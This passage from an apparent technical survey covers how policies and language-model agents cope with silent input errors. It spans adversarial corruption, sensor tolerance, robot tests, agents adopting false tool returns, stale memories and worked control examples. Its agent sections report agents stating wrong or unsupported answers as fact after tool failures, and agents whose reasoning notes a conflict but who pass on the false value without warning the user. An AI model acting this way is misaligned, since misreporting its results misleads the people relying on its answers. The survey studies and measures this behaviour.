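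Natural errors often follow a pattern, so they can be closer to the worst case than randomly injected errors are. In *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined more than 1,100 incomplete columns in 398 public census tables. For 91% of these columns, they could predict very accurately which values were missing from the data in the table's other columns.

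The SAVAGE program searches for the most harmful pattern of plausible errors. It tries different conditions for when an error occurs, such as wages being missing when people have no insurance, then adjusts the details to maximize the damage. Users can rule out patterns that would not happen in practice. Corrupting about 5% of the data in this way did far more harm than random errors.

Zhu and colleagues tested systems that learn from tables of data, but a tester could apply the same idea to a controller such as an autoscaler by searching for the load levels at which missing readings do the most harm. Dropping readings at random would understate the harm if the network loses them mainly during traffic spikes.

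### The worst reading at every step

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, provided a mathematical framework for worst-case readings. In their state-adversarial Markov decision process, the true state is $s$, but an adversary shows the policy a different state $\hat{s}$ from a permitted set $B(s)$. The policy acts on $\hat{s}$, while the reward and the next state depend on $s$. For a fixed policy $\pi$, the worst-case value is

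$$\tilde{V}(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde{V}(s')\big].$$

The minimum selects the most harmful permitted reading, counting both immediate and later rewards. Repeatedly applying the equation to any initial guess for $\tilde{V}$ gives the correct values.

A policy that is optimal with correct readings can do very badly when an adversary alters them. In an example with three states, the optimal policy takes action 2 in state 1 and action 1 in the other two. The adversary shows state 2 when the true state is 1, and state 1 otherwise. The policy then always chooses the wrong action and earns no reward, while a policy that acts at random still earns some because it ignores the readings.

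Zhang and colleagues also proved that no single policy need be best in every state, because protecting one state can mean giving up reward in another. They did, however, find a limit on the loss:

$$\text{loss} \le 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}\, D.$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in one step, ignoring its sign. $D$ is the most that a permitted false reading can change the policy's action probabilities, so it measures the policy's responsiveness. The limit is usually too loose to predict damage. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, no policy can lose more than 100, and the formula gives a limit below 100 only if $D$ is below about 0.5% (calculated).

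The formula is more useful as a guide to training. Zhang and colleagues penalized the policy during training if its action probabilities changed when the reading changed slightly. This significantly improved performance under attack across ten simulated environments, and in several it also improved performance without an attack. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) later trained the policy and the adversary in turns.

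### How inaccurate a sensor can become

These methods start with a limit on the error and calculate the loss. A builder may instead have a limit on the loss and want to know how far a sensor can deteriorate before the policy exceeds that limit. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, solve this problem for policies whose sensors give each possible reading with a known probability.

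Let $Z_0$ be the sensor's expected probabilities, $V(Z)$ the policy's total reward with a sensor $Z$, and $\ell$ the acceptable loss. The policy's tolerance is

$$\delta^* = \max\{\delta : V(Z_0) - V(Z) \le \ell \ \text{ for every } Z \text{ within } \delta \text{ of } Z_0\}.$$

A sensor is within $\delta$ if each of its probabilities differs from the expected value by at most $\delta$. For example, if a sensor is expected to miss 5% of faults and $\delta$ is 0.03, it may miss between 2% and 8%.

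Raising $\delta$ only adds possible sensors, so it cannot lower the worst-case loss. The program can therefore find the largest acceptable $\delta$ by bisection. It tries $\delta = 0.5$, then 0.25 if the worst-case loss is too large or 0.75 if it is acceptable, and keeps halving the interval. About 24 trials locate the answer to within one ten-millionth.

Tolerance varies enormously between tasks. The table gives results for three standard test problems, in which a player listens at two doors to find out which one hides a tiger, a carer decides whether a crying baby is hungry, and a rover decides which rocks to sample:

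| Problem | Tolerance for a 5% loss | Tolerance for a 25% loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| Baby | 0.027 | 0.141 |
| Rocks | 0.141 | 0.706 |

A change of one percentage point in the sensor's accuracy could therefore reduce the reward of the player listening for the tiger by more than 5%, but it would barely affect the rover's reward. In the rock problem, even the worst possible sensor reduces the reward by no more than 35%.

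A policy designed for a poor sensor can tolerate more error. Kraske and colleagues compared two policies for inspecting parts, one designed for a machine that is 99% accurate and the other for a machine that is about 90% accurate. Each policy accepted about 1% of faulty parts when used with the machine it was designed for. The policy for the less accurate machine tolerated much more inaccuracy as long as the acceptable share of faulty parts was below about half.

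A simplified example shows how a policy with less accurate inputs can tolerate more input error. Inspector A has a 99% accurate machine and accepts a part after one pass. Inspector B has a 90% accurate machine and accepts a part only after two passes in a row. Both accept 1% of faulty parts, since B's rate is $0.1^2$. If the factory can tolerate accepting 5% of faulty parts, A's machine can be wrong up to 5% of the time, but B's can be wrong about 22% of the time, because $0.22^2$ is about 0.05. However, at the original accuracies, B rejects 19% of good parts, compared with 1% for A. Kraske and colleagues' measure for this case counted only the faulty parts accepted, so it would miss the good parts rejected.

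Some faults stay the same, while others depend on what has happened so far. Suppose a rover can cross sand with small, angular grains or large, smooth ones, but gets stuck in sand with large, angular grains. It comes to sand of this last kind and measures size, then texture. If it correctly reads "large", a false reading of "smooth" sends it into the sand. If it has already misread the size as "small", a correct reading of "angular" does the same. A sensor with a constant bias towards "smooth" therefore does harm in the first case and prevents it in the second, but a fault that depends on the earlier reading can do harm in both.

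With an acceptable loss of 10%, the rover in this example tolerated a deviation of 0.108 for constant faults and 0.101 for history-dependent ones. The history-dependent figure is always a safe estimate for constant faults, and it is much easier to calculate. The program calculated the history-dependent figure in about 31 minutes for a problem with 1.5 million combined states, whereas the calculation for constant faults ran out of memory on a version of the tiger problem with only 14 states.

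The method requires a full model of the task and a policy with a limited number of memory states, so it does not apply directly to a large neural network. It also assumes that previously impossible readings remain impossible, so it does not cover a unit error that produces unfamiliar values. A frozen sensor falls outside any small $\delta$ because it is certain to repeat the old reading even after the state has changed.

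### Robots whose surroundings change mid-task

Researchers still have to test large neural networks by experiment. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 robot policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. In each of 8,000 simulated cases, the program records the robot's actions in an undisturbed run, then replays them exactly in a second run until the robot's hand gets close to an object. The program then makes one lasting change, and the policy has to continue from there.

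Every policy succeeded less often after the change, by between 11.0 and 25.7 percentage points. The kind of change made a large difference:

| Change during the task | Fall in success across policies, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Target or destination moves | 21.2 to 52.4 |
| Camera shifts or image noise begins | 13.3 to 49.7 |
| Lighting, visual theme or clutter changes | 1.2 to 16.2 |
| Obstacle appears | 1.8 to 8.3 |

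Only the camera and noise cases involve a fault in the robot's inputs. When the target moves, the new images are correct, but the robot may still be carrying out movements it planned from earlier images.

Ranking the policies only by how much their success rates dropped would put SmolVLA first, even though it fails most often. Its success rate dropped the least, by 11.0 points from 26.1% to 15.0%, but it failed after the change in 56.1% of the cases it had solved without one. MolmoAct2's success rate dropped more, from 80.3% to 66.9%, but it failed in only 20.8% of the cases it had solved without the change.

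For three policies, Zhang, Jin and colleagues also ran the camera cases with the camera in its new position from the start:

| Policy | Normal camera | Shifted from the start | Shifted mid-task |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

Moving the camera later did less damage on average because the robot had already made progress. But in 84 cases, a policy succeeded with either camera position from the start and failed when the camera moved during the task. A test that sets every fault before the run begins would miss these failures. HiMem-WAM's average was unchanged because the 66 cases it lost were offset by 67 that it gained.

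Most of these policies plan several movements at once and carry them out before receiving a new image. After a change, six policies with detailed records made an average of two to seven outdated movements before the next image arrived. More frequent images did not solve the problem. Across 18 combinations of policy and image interval, success rates remained 11.1 to 23.0 percentage points lower after a change than without one. X-VLA did worse with more frequent images, succeeding after a change 10.8% of the time with a new image every two movements and 39.2% with one every sixteen.

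Repairing noisy images helped X-VLA somewhat. In 300 cases with image noise, a program checked each image before X-VLA received it and cleaned those of poor quality. The program did not know when the noise began and had no clean image for comparison. The success rate after the noise began rose from 40.7% to 47.7%, a gain of 7.0 points (95% interval 3.0 to 11.3). Without added noise, the rate barely changed, from 66.7% to 67.0%. In the noisy cases, the repair turned 33 failed runs into successes but caused 12 other runs to fail.

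Cleaning every image worked about as well, with 47.3% success, so the experiment does not show that the quality check was necessary. Such a check would probably not detect a shifted camera, because the camera's images would be as sharp as before.

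## Testing language-model agents on wrong and outdated information

A robot policy that receives sharp images from a shifted camera has little to check them against. A language-model agent reads its inputs as text, so it can compare a value with what its model learned in training, look for a second source, or redo a calculation.

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model writes a request to a tool, such as a search engine, a program that runs code, or a second language model. The surrounding software adds the tool's reply, called its return, to the text the model reads. The model then makes another request or gives its final answer. Notes from earlier sessions enter the text in the same way. If the request succeeds but the return is false and plausible, the agent has received a silent defect.

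Besides the damage, testers can therefore study whether the agent used the false value, whether it checked the value first, and whether it warned the user.

### How often agents adopt a false value

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered the output of three tools used by agents built on 14 models. The adoption rate is the share of runs with false tool output in which the agent's final answer repeats the false content. The override rate is the same measure, limited to items that the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The second rate is needed because people give agents tools to supply what the model lacks, and an agent that cannot answer a question alone has little reason to reject a plausible result.

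The alterations differed by tool:

- In web search, the agents answered 418 factual questions. The false answer had once been right or was easy to confuse with the right one. Results about the German chancellor, for example, named Olaf Scholz, who had left office.
- In the sub-agent test, the agents summarised documents with the help of a second model, which returned five sentences on each. One main claim was false. A summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the Transformer network, said that the design relies on convolution instead of attention.
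- In code execution, the agents solved 300 arithmetic problems. The testers multiplied or divided every number the code printed by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and in half of the problems they also reversed its sign.

| Average over 14 models | Web search | Sub-agent | Code execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without the tool | 54.7% | 28.8% | 85.3% |
| Adoption rate | 68.0% | 40.1% | 35.5% |
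| Override rate | 56.4% | 26.8% | 33.5% |

Agents adopted roughly four in five false answers to questions they could not answer alone (calculated from the search averages), which is hard to call a mistake. The override rate is more worrying, because agents replaced a correct answer with a false one on more than half of the questions they could answer alone. Four models closer to the frontier, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, still had override rates of 33% to 40% on a smaller set of search questions.

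The sub-agent figure looks low partly because a summary can omit the altered claim. When six of the models received true summaries, their final answers were correct on the main claim 68.1% of the time. The same six repeated the false claim 39.0% of the time, so a false claim reached the final answer more than half as often as a true one.

The override rate for search was above one half even on questions whose answers never change, so the risk that an agent's own knowledge is out of date can't fully explain why it defers to a search engine. For example, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth when they had no tool, but several switched to Albert II after reading altered search results.

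The search test was also harsher than ordinary use, where another page would often contradict a false result. Yang and colleagues rewrote every passage relevant to the answer, dropped results that still contained the correct answer, and returned the same false value if the agent repeated its search. The test resembles a case where a master table contains a wrong price and every place the agent looks gives that same price.

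The agents had more opportunity to check the tool in the arithmetic test. Most models could solve most of the problems unaided, and an agent could have exposed the fault by asking the tool for 1 + 1. The agents still adopted about half of the false results that kept the correct sign on problems they could solve. They rejected results with a reversed sign more often, which lowered the average adoption rate.

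Agents adopted less plausible errors less often. When the search results gave the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" as the name of the chancellor, agents adopted it in 12.6% of cases. They adopted invented names and absurd numbers in 36.9%. An agent can reject "11" simply because it isn't a name, but rejecting an invented name requires knowing that no such person holds the post.

The same errors did more harm in longer tasks. On 54 tasks in which six models had to retrieve a fact and then calculate with it, accuracy was above 98% when both returns were correct and between 20% and 26% when both were false.

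Whether a false value comes from a tool or from the user can also affect how often agents adopt it. Agents adopted 40.2% of the false arithmetic results when a tool returned them, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output in the prompt. For search results, the two rates were nearly equal. Agents given the output in the prompt also had no tool to call, which may account for part of the arithmetic gap. Still, a tester who pastes false values into a prompt may badly underestimate how often an agent will adopt them when a tool returns them.

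### Doubts that do not reach the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before answering. The full reasoning was available for two Qwen models. In the runs where these models adopted a false arithmetic result in their final answers, the reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases and contained the correct value in 73% and 64%, respectively.

Across the search and arithmetic tests, only 4.2% of the answers that contained a false value came with a warning to the user. One model, Muse Glimmer, produced most of these warnings, and without it the share was 1.5%. Agents also made more tool calls when the tools returned false values, especially in arithmetic, which is another sign that they had detected something odd.

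The Qwen figures may not hold for other models. For the GPT models, which supply only a summary of their reasoning, between 4% and 15% of such runs mentioned a conflict. The summaries may omit doubts that the full reasoning contained, which could explain the difference.

Yang and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to tell false arithmetic returns from true ones in three models. The probes separated them almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.993. The networks therefore contained information that distinguished true returns from false ones, although a probe can also pick up patterns in how the testers made the errors, such as reversed signs.

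### When a tool is worse than no tool

Blackwell's theorem implies that a decision-maker who knows how unreliable a signal is can do at least as well with it as without it. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents meet that standard. The researchers kept the instructions and available actions the same and varied only whether the tool returned true evidence, misleading evidence or no evidence. Without evidence, the agent had to rely on the model's existing knowledge.

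The last column below, calculated from their results, gives the largest share of questions on which the tool could mislead the agent before the agent would do better without the tool.

| Task and model | True evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 56% |
| Multi-step questions, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 21% |
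| Fact checking, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 23% |
| Arithmetic with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 45% |

The first two rows give F1 scores, which measure how much the wording of an answer overlaps with that of the correct one, and the others give the percentage correct. In every row, the agent scored far lower with misleading evidence than with no evidence. GPT-4o has a lower break-even share than Qwen2.5-7B because it could answer more questions unaided and so gained less from a good tool.

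For the multi-step questions, the misleading evidence in the table consisted of paragraphs from the wrong pages. Choosing wrong paragraphs that were closer to the topic raised the Qwen score only to 9.5. The score fell mainly because the errors persisted. When only the early evidence was misleading and later requests could return the truth, the score was 39.1, not far below the 44.8 with true evidence throughout.

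An F1 score does not distinguish a false answer from a refusal. Some of these agents may have found nothing relevant and said so, which would be sensible but still score near zero. The models are also old, and a newer one might be better at falling back on its own knowledge.

### Checking a value and adopting it

*When Tools Silently Lie* presents ToxicBench, a benchmark that measures separately whether an agent verifies a figure and whether the figure is right. The distinction matters because users may assume that a "verified" figure is right. ToxicBench alters what a tool returns but leaves the source table intact, so an agent can still find the correct answer by checking the table. In one task, the table shows that Store B had the highest revenue, $450,000, but the tool returns the same amount for Store A. Checking whether the amount is reasonable would not reveal the error, so the agent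 has to reread the rows.

The main evaluation used 118 tasks and agents built on a GPT model in three software frameworks. The agents completed 92% to 99% of the tasks when they received true returns, and success fell by 26 to 39 percentage points with false ones. These averages include runs in which the agent never made the request that would have triggered the false return. If those runs succeeded as often as runs with true returns, success fell by roughly 30 to 53 points in the runs that received a false return (calculated).

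A check counts only if the agent makes a new tool call after receiving the false value and obtains relevant evidence. Writing "verified" in the answer does not count. An agent can adopt the false value without checking it, adopt it despite checking, or check it and recover.

Agents checked more often for some errors than for others. Across nine combinations of model and framework, they checked in an average of 67% of cases when the false return was an outdated description of the data. The average was only 21% when the false return was a total multiplied by some factor, which gives an agent little reason to look again.

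Agents that checked did not always recover. In one experiment, data returned later could also be false, with a probability between 25% and 100%. Across 1,572 runs, the scoring program found 101 in which an agent checked and still adopted the false value. In 78 of these, every check returned altered data. In the other 23, at least one check returned unaltered data, but the program could match only one of those to the correct answer. These runs therefore provide little evidence that agents saw the correct answer and rejected it.

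A smaller experiment with 24 tasks on public tables supports this reading. After a false first result, agents answered correctly in 95 of 96 runs when a second look gave them clean data, and in none of 96 when the second look was fully corrupted too. As with Klymenko's water tank, the outcome depended on whether the second reading had a different cause of error from the first. Every check in the main benchmark went back to the same files, so none had a fully separate source.

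### Outdated memories

An agent that stores what it learns will eventually hold several versions of the same fact. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) gives the example of an agent that stores "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and later "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". Most memory systems retrieve the stored sentences most similar to the question. A question about Sagan's current team is equally similar to both, so the search doesn't favor the newer one.

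Murshed collected 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as sports teams and heads of government, and tested memory systems on 468 of them. Plain similarity search put an outdated version first for 53% of the questions. Sorting the two best matches by date put the current version first for 93% of the questions, up from 46%.

The sorting did not reliably improve the answers. When language models answered from the five sentences the memory returned, one model's accuracy fell from 56% to 33% after the sorting, while another's rose from 61% to 68%. The text still contained the old versions beside the new one.

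To isolate this effect, Murshed compared two memories that returned the same first sentence for every question. One kept the old versions and listed them after the current one, while the other had overwritten them:

| What the memory returned | Qwen2.5-14B | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Current version first, old versions after it | 32.7% | 68.4% |
| Current version first, old versions removed | 98.3% | 97.9% |
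| Old versions kept, with dates shown | 98.3% | 95.7% |

A test that scores only the first result would rate the two memories as equal, though their answer scores differ by 65.6 points for one model and 29.5 for the other. The order of the sentences caused part of the harm. When Murshed reversed it, date sorting went from 23 points worse than plain search to 14 points better for Qwen2.5-14B, apparently because this model tended to use whichever version came last. Showing the year with each sentence nearly closed the gap for both models.

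Overwriting works only if the software detects that two sentences concern the same fact. A memory that merged similar sentences put the current version first for 86% of questions when every sentence gave the full name, but for 51% when later sentences used a short name, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard.

Existing memory products failed in different ways on a sample of 150 facts. Graphiti marked most old versions as invalid when a new one arrived, but its default search ignored the marks. Making the search use them raised the share of questions whose first result was current from 35% to 83%. One release of Mem0 could give an old sentence the label of the new one. A check of the labels alone would have rated Mem0's first result as current for 91% of the facts, but the text was current for only 57%.

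In the main experiments, facts arrived in the order they became true, so the last sentence to arrive was always right. When a message is delayed, the last one to arrive may be out of date. In the AWS outage, for example, the slow Enactor wrote an old plan over a newer one. Murshed found that every method was affected when the dates or the order of arrival were wrong.

A system can leave the outdated text in place and add a correction, instead of replacing the text. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (Shepard, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. Each text was about 6,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and contained one outdated fact. Each question required combining two facts. Shepard kept only the questions that the model answered correctly from a corrected text and incorrectly from the outdated one.

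A single correction placed beside the old text fixed about a third of these failures. When Shepard added the same correction along with 511 updates about other facts, it fixed less than a tenth. Adding the same amount of text without any updates did much less harm, so the competing updates caused most of the decline. The model did better on questions that needed a single fact, but even on those, the best method scored about 20 points lower than the model did with a corrected text.

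The wording of a correction strongly affected whether the model used it. The model used 93% of corrections that repeated the question they answered, compared with 44% of those that stated only the new fact. But it also adopted false values 88% of the time when they came with the question, so this wording made the model follow updates whether or not they were true.

Yang and colleagues' agents gave up correct answers when given false search results, while Shepard's model kept relying on an outdated text despite a true correction. These seemingly conflicting results could both arise if the models follow whichever text most directly addresses the question, regardless of how likely it is to be true. The rewritten search results addressed the question directly, and an ordinary correction often did not. This explanation remains a conjecture because the two tests used different models and tasks.

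### Silent errors and visible failures

An agent can make up a value when a tool returns an error message instead of data. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, built a test environment with real files, databases and a local web server. They gave four agents 30 multi-step tasks and made a tool fail in one of nine ways. Some failures were visible, such as a denied permission, and others were silent, such as a query that returned only some of the rows.

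Across 2,100 runs with a planned fault, the agents gave a correct answer in 46%, reported a failure or gave no result in 37%, and stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17%. Kaynar and colleagues call this last outcome fabrication. Its share ranged from 6% for the best agent to 26% for the worst. It also varied with the fault:

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Reported failure or no result |
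|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

The agents fabricated most when they received partial data, and they usually reported honestly when they were refused permission. An honest report is much safer for someone who relies on the agent, even though the agents completed far fewer of the tasks where permission was refused. Like these agents, the AWS Support Center's safeguard could respond to a missing answer but not to an invalid one.

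"Fabrication" here covers more than invented numbers. In one run, an agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. It had correctly added up the half of the rows that the tool returned, but treated them as the whole table. The 38.3% figure is probably an underestimate for partial data, because in 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, the fault didn't change what the tool returned.

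Partial data and refused permissions may affect different tasks, so Kaynar and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison in which the same request failed in the same task and only the response changed. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after misleading partial data, 19.8% after an empty result and 16.0% after an explicit refusal. The gap between partial data and refusal varied by agent. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and none with a refusal, while Llama-3.1-8B did so in 37% and 33%, respectively.

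In 91% of the runs with partial or malformed data, the agents repeated the faulty request at most once, so they had little chance to notice the problem. Kaynar and colleagues report that agents that repeated a visibly failing request three or more times fabricated less often, in 7.0% of runs compared with 20.7% for those that repeated it at most once. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because partial data produce no visible failure and those runs automatically fall into the low-repeat group.

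When the experimenters removed written reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, but the share of correct answers did not change. Reasoning can thus keep some bad data out of the answer, even though the Qwen models often worked out the correct value in their reasoning and then gave the false one.

### What the tests leave out

In all of these tool tests, the experimenters injected the errors themselves. The adoption rates therefore measure how often an agent accepts a false value it has received, and can't be used to estimate how often tools return false values in ordinary use. As an illustration, if 1% of an agent's searches returned a plausible false answer and the agent adopted 68% of them, about 0.7% of its answers would be wrong for this reason. Real errors may also differ from injected ones. Yang and colleagues had a language model blend each false answer smoothly into the page,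 whereas a real page may contain contradictions that reveal the error. Injection can also go wrong, and an audit for *When Tools Silently Lie* flagged 204 of 3,319 recorded alterations as possibly faulty.

ToxicBench's data sets are small. Its numerical tables have 4 to 12 rows, so an agent can check a total by reading the whole table. With a million rows, it would need a tool to check the total, quite possibly the same tool that produced the error. Some of the 118 tasks also differ from one another only in a line of instructions or a severity label, so together they provide less independent evidence than 118 unrelated tasks would.

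Programs did most of the scoring. For the search test, a language model judged whether each answer had adopted the false value. It agreed with human reviewers on 197 of 200 answers and missed three adoptions. ToxicBench's scoring program agreed with human reviewers on 192 of 200 runs and marked eight correct answers as wrong. Finer judgements were less reliable. When Kaynar and colleagues asked two language models to sort runs into detailed types of behaviour, such as drifting from the goal or retrying in a loop, the models' agreement was only 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.91 when the only choices were correct, fabricated and honest failure.

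Most of these tests also score only the answer and don't measure the consequences of acting on it. The arithmetic test counts one adoption whether the agent repeats a result that is 1% too high or one that is twice the true value. If the number were a demand figure in the order-quantity formula, the first error would raise costs by almost nothing and the second by 6%. If it were the order size itself, doubling it would raise costs by 25%. Besanson's ordering agents are an exception, because each of their decisions had a cost.

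## Judging whether a more capable policy suffers more

Besanson gave the same ordering task to four Claude language models of increasing price, and all four turned false prices into wrong orders about equally often. Greater capability can either increase or reduce the harm from false inputs. A more capable policy may respond to its inputs more accurately or compare more options before it acts, which can make a false input more harmful. It may also notice more often that an input is wrong, which reduces the damage.

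### Accurate responses to a false price

Besanson's task was a newsvendor problem, the standard model of a shop that must place a single order before it knows demand. The shop loses sales if it orders too little and has to throw away unsold stock if it orders too much.

As an illustration, suppose a shop sells an item for €10, unsold items are worth nothing, and demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. One more unit is worth ordering as long as €10 times the chance of selling it exceeds its cost. With selling price $p$ and unit cost $c$, the best order $Q^*$ therefore satisfies

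$$P(\text{demand} \le Q^*) = \frac{p-c}{p}.$$

At the true cost of €6, the right-hand side is 40% and the best order is 95 units. If the system still shows an old cost of €4, the right-hand side becomes 60% and the shop orders 105. The larger order lowers the shop's expected profit by €10.1, from €322.7 to €312.6.

Another shop ignores the cost and always orders 100 units. It loses €2.5 whether the recorded cost is current or stale. Its order is half as far from the best one as the 105 units were, and the loss grows roughly with the square of the distance. A third shop moves its order only half as far as the formula recommends, to 97.5 units when it sees €6 and 102.5 when it sees €4. The average losses are:

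| Share of stale costs | Optimal rule | Half response | Always 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | €0.0 | €0.6 | €2.5 |
| 10% | €1.0 | €1.1 | €2.5 |
| 25% | €2.5 | €1.9 | €2.5 |
| 50% | €5.1 | €3.2 | €2.5 |

The optimal rule does worse than the fixed order once more than about a quarter of the costs are stale. The half response is the best of the three when between about 12% and 37% of the costs are stale.

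Ignoring an input helps only if the fixed action is sensible. Always ordering 100 units does well because that is the right order for a cost of €5, midway between the two costs. A shop that always ordered 130 would have zero degradation, but this would be a poor choice because it would lose €109 whether its cost data were current or stale.

Besanson calls this kind of protection an "incompetence shield" and observed it in a pilot with one model, Claude Sonnet 5. With a simple prompt, the model's orders did not change with the price, so no stale price led to a wrong order. But even with correct prices, these orders cost $2,520 more than the best ones. When the prompt included the ordering formula, the orders followed the price almost perfectly, and 42% of stale prices led to wrong orders, compared with 43% for a program that applied the formula exactly.

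The pilot changed the prompt but not the model, so it provides little evidence about what happens when someone buys a better model. It does show that an improvement any developer would want can make an agent more exposed to bad data.

### How strongly to respond

The best response to an unreliable input has a simple form in one general case. Suppose the best action equals the input's true value, which has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the loss is the squared distance between the chosen action and the best one. A share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs are false, and each false value is drawn independently from the same distribution as the true ones.

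Because true and false values follow the same distribution, a reading $y$ is genuine with probability $1-\varepsilon$ whatever its size. If it is genuine, the true value is $y$. If it is false, it carries no information, and the best guess is $\mu$. The best action is therefore

$$a(y) = (1-\varepsilon)\,y + \varepsilon\mu = \mu + (1-\varepsilon)(y-\mu).$$

If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its inputs is false, a policy should scale its response to a departure from the mean by $1-\varepsilon$. For example, if one in ten inputs is false, it should move 90% as far as it would with perfect data.

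For any other response factor $b$, the average cost is

$$\sigma^2\big[1 - 2b(1-\varepsilon) + b^2\big].$$

Setting $b$ to 1 gives the cost of full trust, $2\varepsilon\sigma^2$, and setting it to 0 gives the cost of ignoring the input, $\sigma^2$. With the best factor, the cost is $\varepsilon(2-\varepsilon)\sigma^2$. A policy that could tell which inputs were false would use $\mu$ for those and trust the others completely, at a cost of $\varepsilon\sigma^2$. In units of $\sigma^2$:

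| Share of false inputs | Full trust | Best response factor | False inputs identified | Input ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.040 | 0.0396 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1 |

When false inputs are rare, responding slightly less to every input barely reduces the loss. If 10% of inputs are false, it removes a twentieth of the loss, while identifying the false ones removes half. Responding less helps more when defects are common, or when a policy responds too strongly even to correct data.

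Fully trusting the input becomes worse than ignoring it when more than half of the inputs are replaced with random draws. This agrees with the shop example, where the break-even point was a quarter of inputs being wrong. If the true cost is equally likely to be €4 or €6, half of the randomly drawn costs will happen to be right, so replacing 50% of the inputs makes only 25% of them wrong.

The more accurately a policy learns from perfect data, the closer its response factor gets to 1. If its training data contain false values at the rate it will encounter in service, the factor approaches $1-\varepsilon$ instead as learning becomes more accurate. By Blackwell's theorem, a policy that has learned this factor does at least as well as one that ignores the input.

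The formula no longer holds if false values look different from true ones. For example, when a unit error multiplies a reading by 12, the best rule follows ordinary readings almost fully and ignores the enormous ones. A flexible network can learn this rule from examples, but a rule that applies the same response factor to every reading cannot represent it.

A simple rule can also be more responsive than a learned policy. In tests by Khilji and colleagues, the threshold rule reacted so sharply to late readings that it did far worse than the learned autoscaler.

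### Optimal controllers can have tiny safety margins

If a policy's actions affect its later readings, an accurate response to slightly wrong data can make the whole system unstable. Similarly, the critical delay in the queues became shorter as customers reacted more strongly.

Control engineers met this problem with the linear-quadratic regulator, which minimises squared errors and control effort in a linear system. If it can observe the full state, it has a guaranteed safety margin of 60 degrees and 6 decibels. In a system with one input, this means it stays stable if its commands have only half their expected effect, or if they lag by a sixth of a cycle.

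When the readings are noisy or incomplete, the optimal controller estimates the state with a Kalman filter and then applies the same rule to the estimate. *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows with a counterexample that this combination, unlike the rule alone, has no guaranteed margin.

The counterexample has two state variables, one sensor and one command. Let $q$ be the weight that the designer gives to keeping the state on target, compared with saving control effort, and let $w$ be the strength of random disturbances compared with sensor noise. The controller and the filter then have the gains

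$$f = 2 + \sqrt{4+q}, \qquad d = 2 + \sqrt{4+w}.$$

The system becomes unstable if the sensor reads too high by more than a fraction $1/(fd)$. This margin is 5.6% with $q = w = 1$ and 0.7% with $q = w = 100$ (both calculated), and raising either $q$ or $w$ can make it arbitrarily small. A designer who asks for tighter control therefore gets a controller that performs better when the sensor is correct but becomes unstable at a smaller calibration error.

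Doyle constructed the system to settle a question about guarantees, and the same design method leaves comfortable margins in other systems. But good performance on an accurate model is no evidence of a safe margin, so an engineer has to calculate or test the margin separately.

### Searching more options

A policy that estimates the value of several options and picks the highest tends to pick one that it has overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) analysed and named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose every option is worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest one averages 0.85 with 3 options, 1.54 with 10 and 2.51 with 100.

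Choosing the overrated option does not worsen the result here, because all the options are equally good. When the options differ, a policy that chooses from more of them can overestimate its choice by more and still get a better result. If the true values also vary with a standard deviation of 1, the chosen option is worth 0.60 on average with 3 options and 1.77 with 100, and its estimate averages twice its true value in both cases (calculated).

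The overestimate shrinks when the true values are further apart, because errors then seldom change which option ranks first. Smith and Winkler's original figures for this case came from a faulty simulation. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figures and reached the same conclusion.

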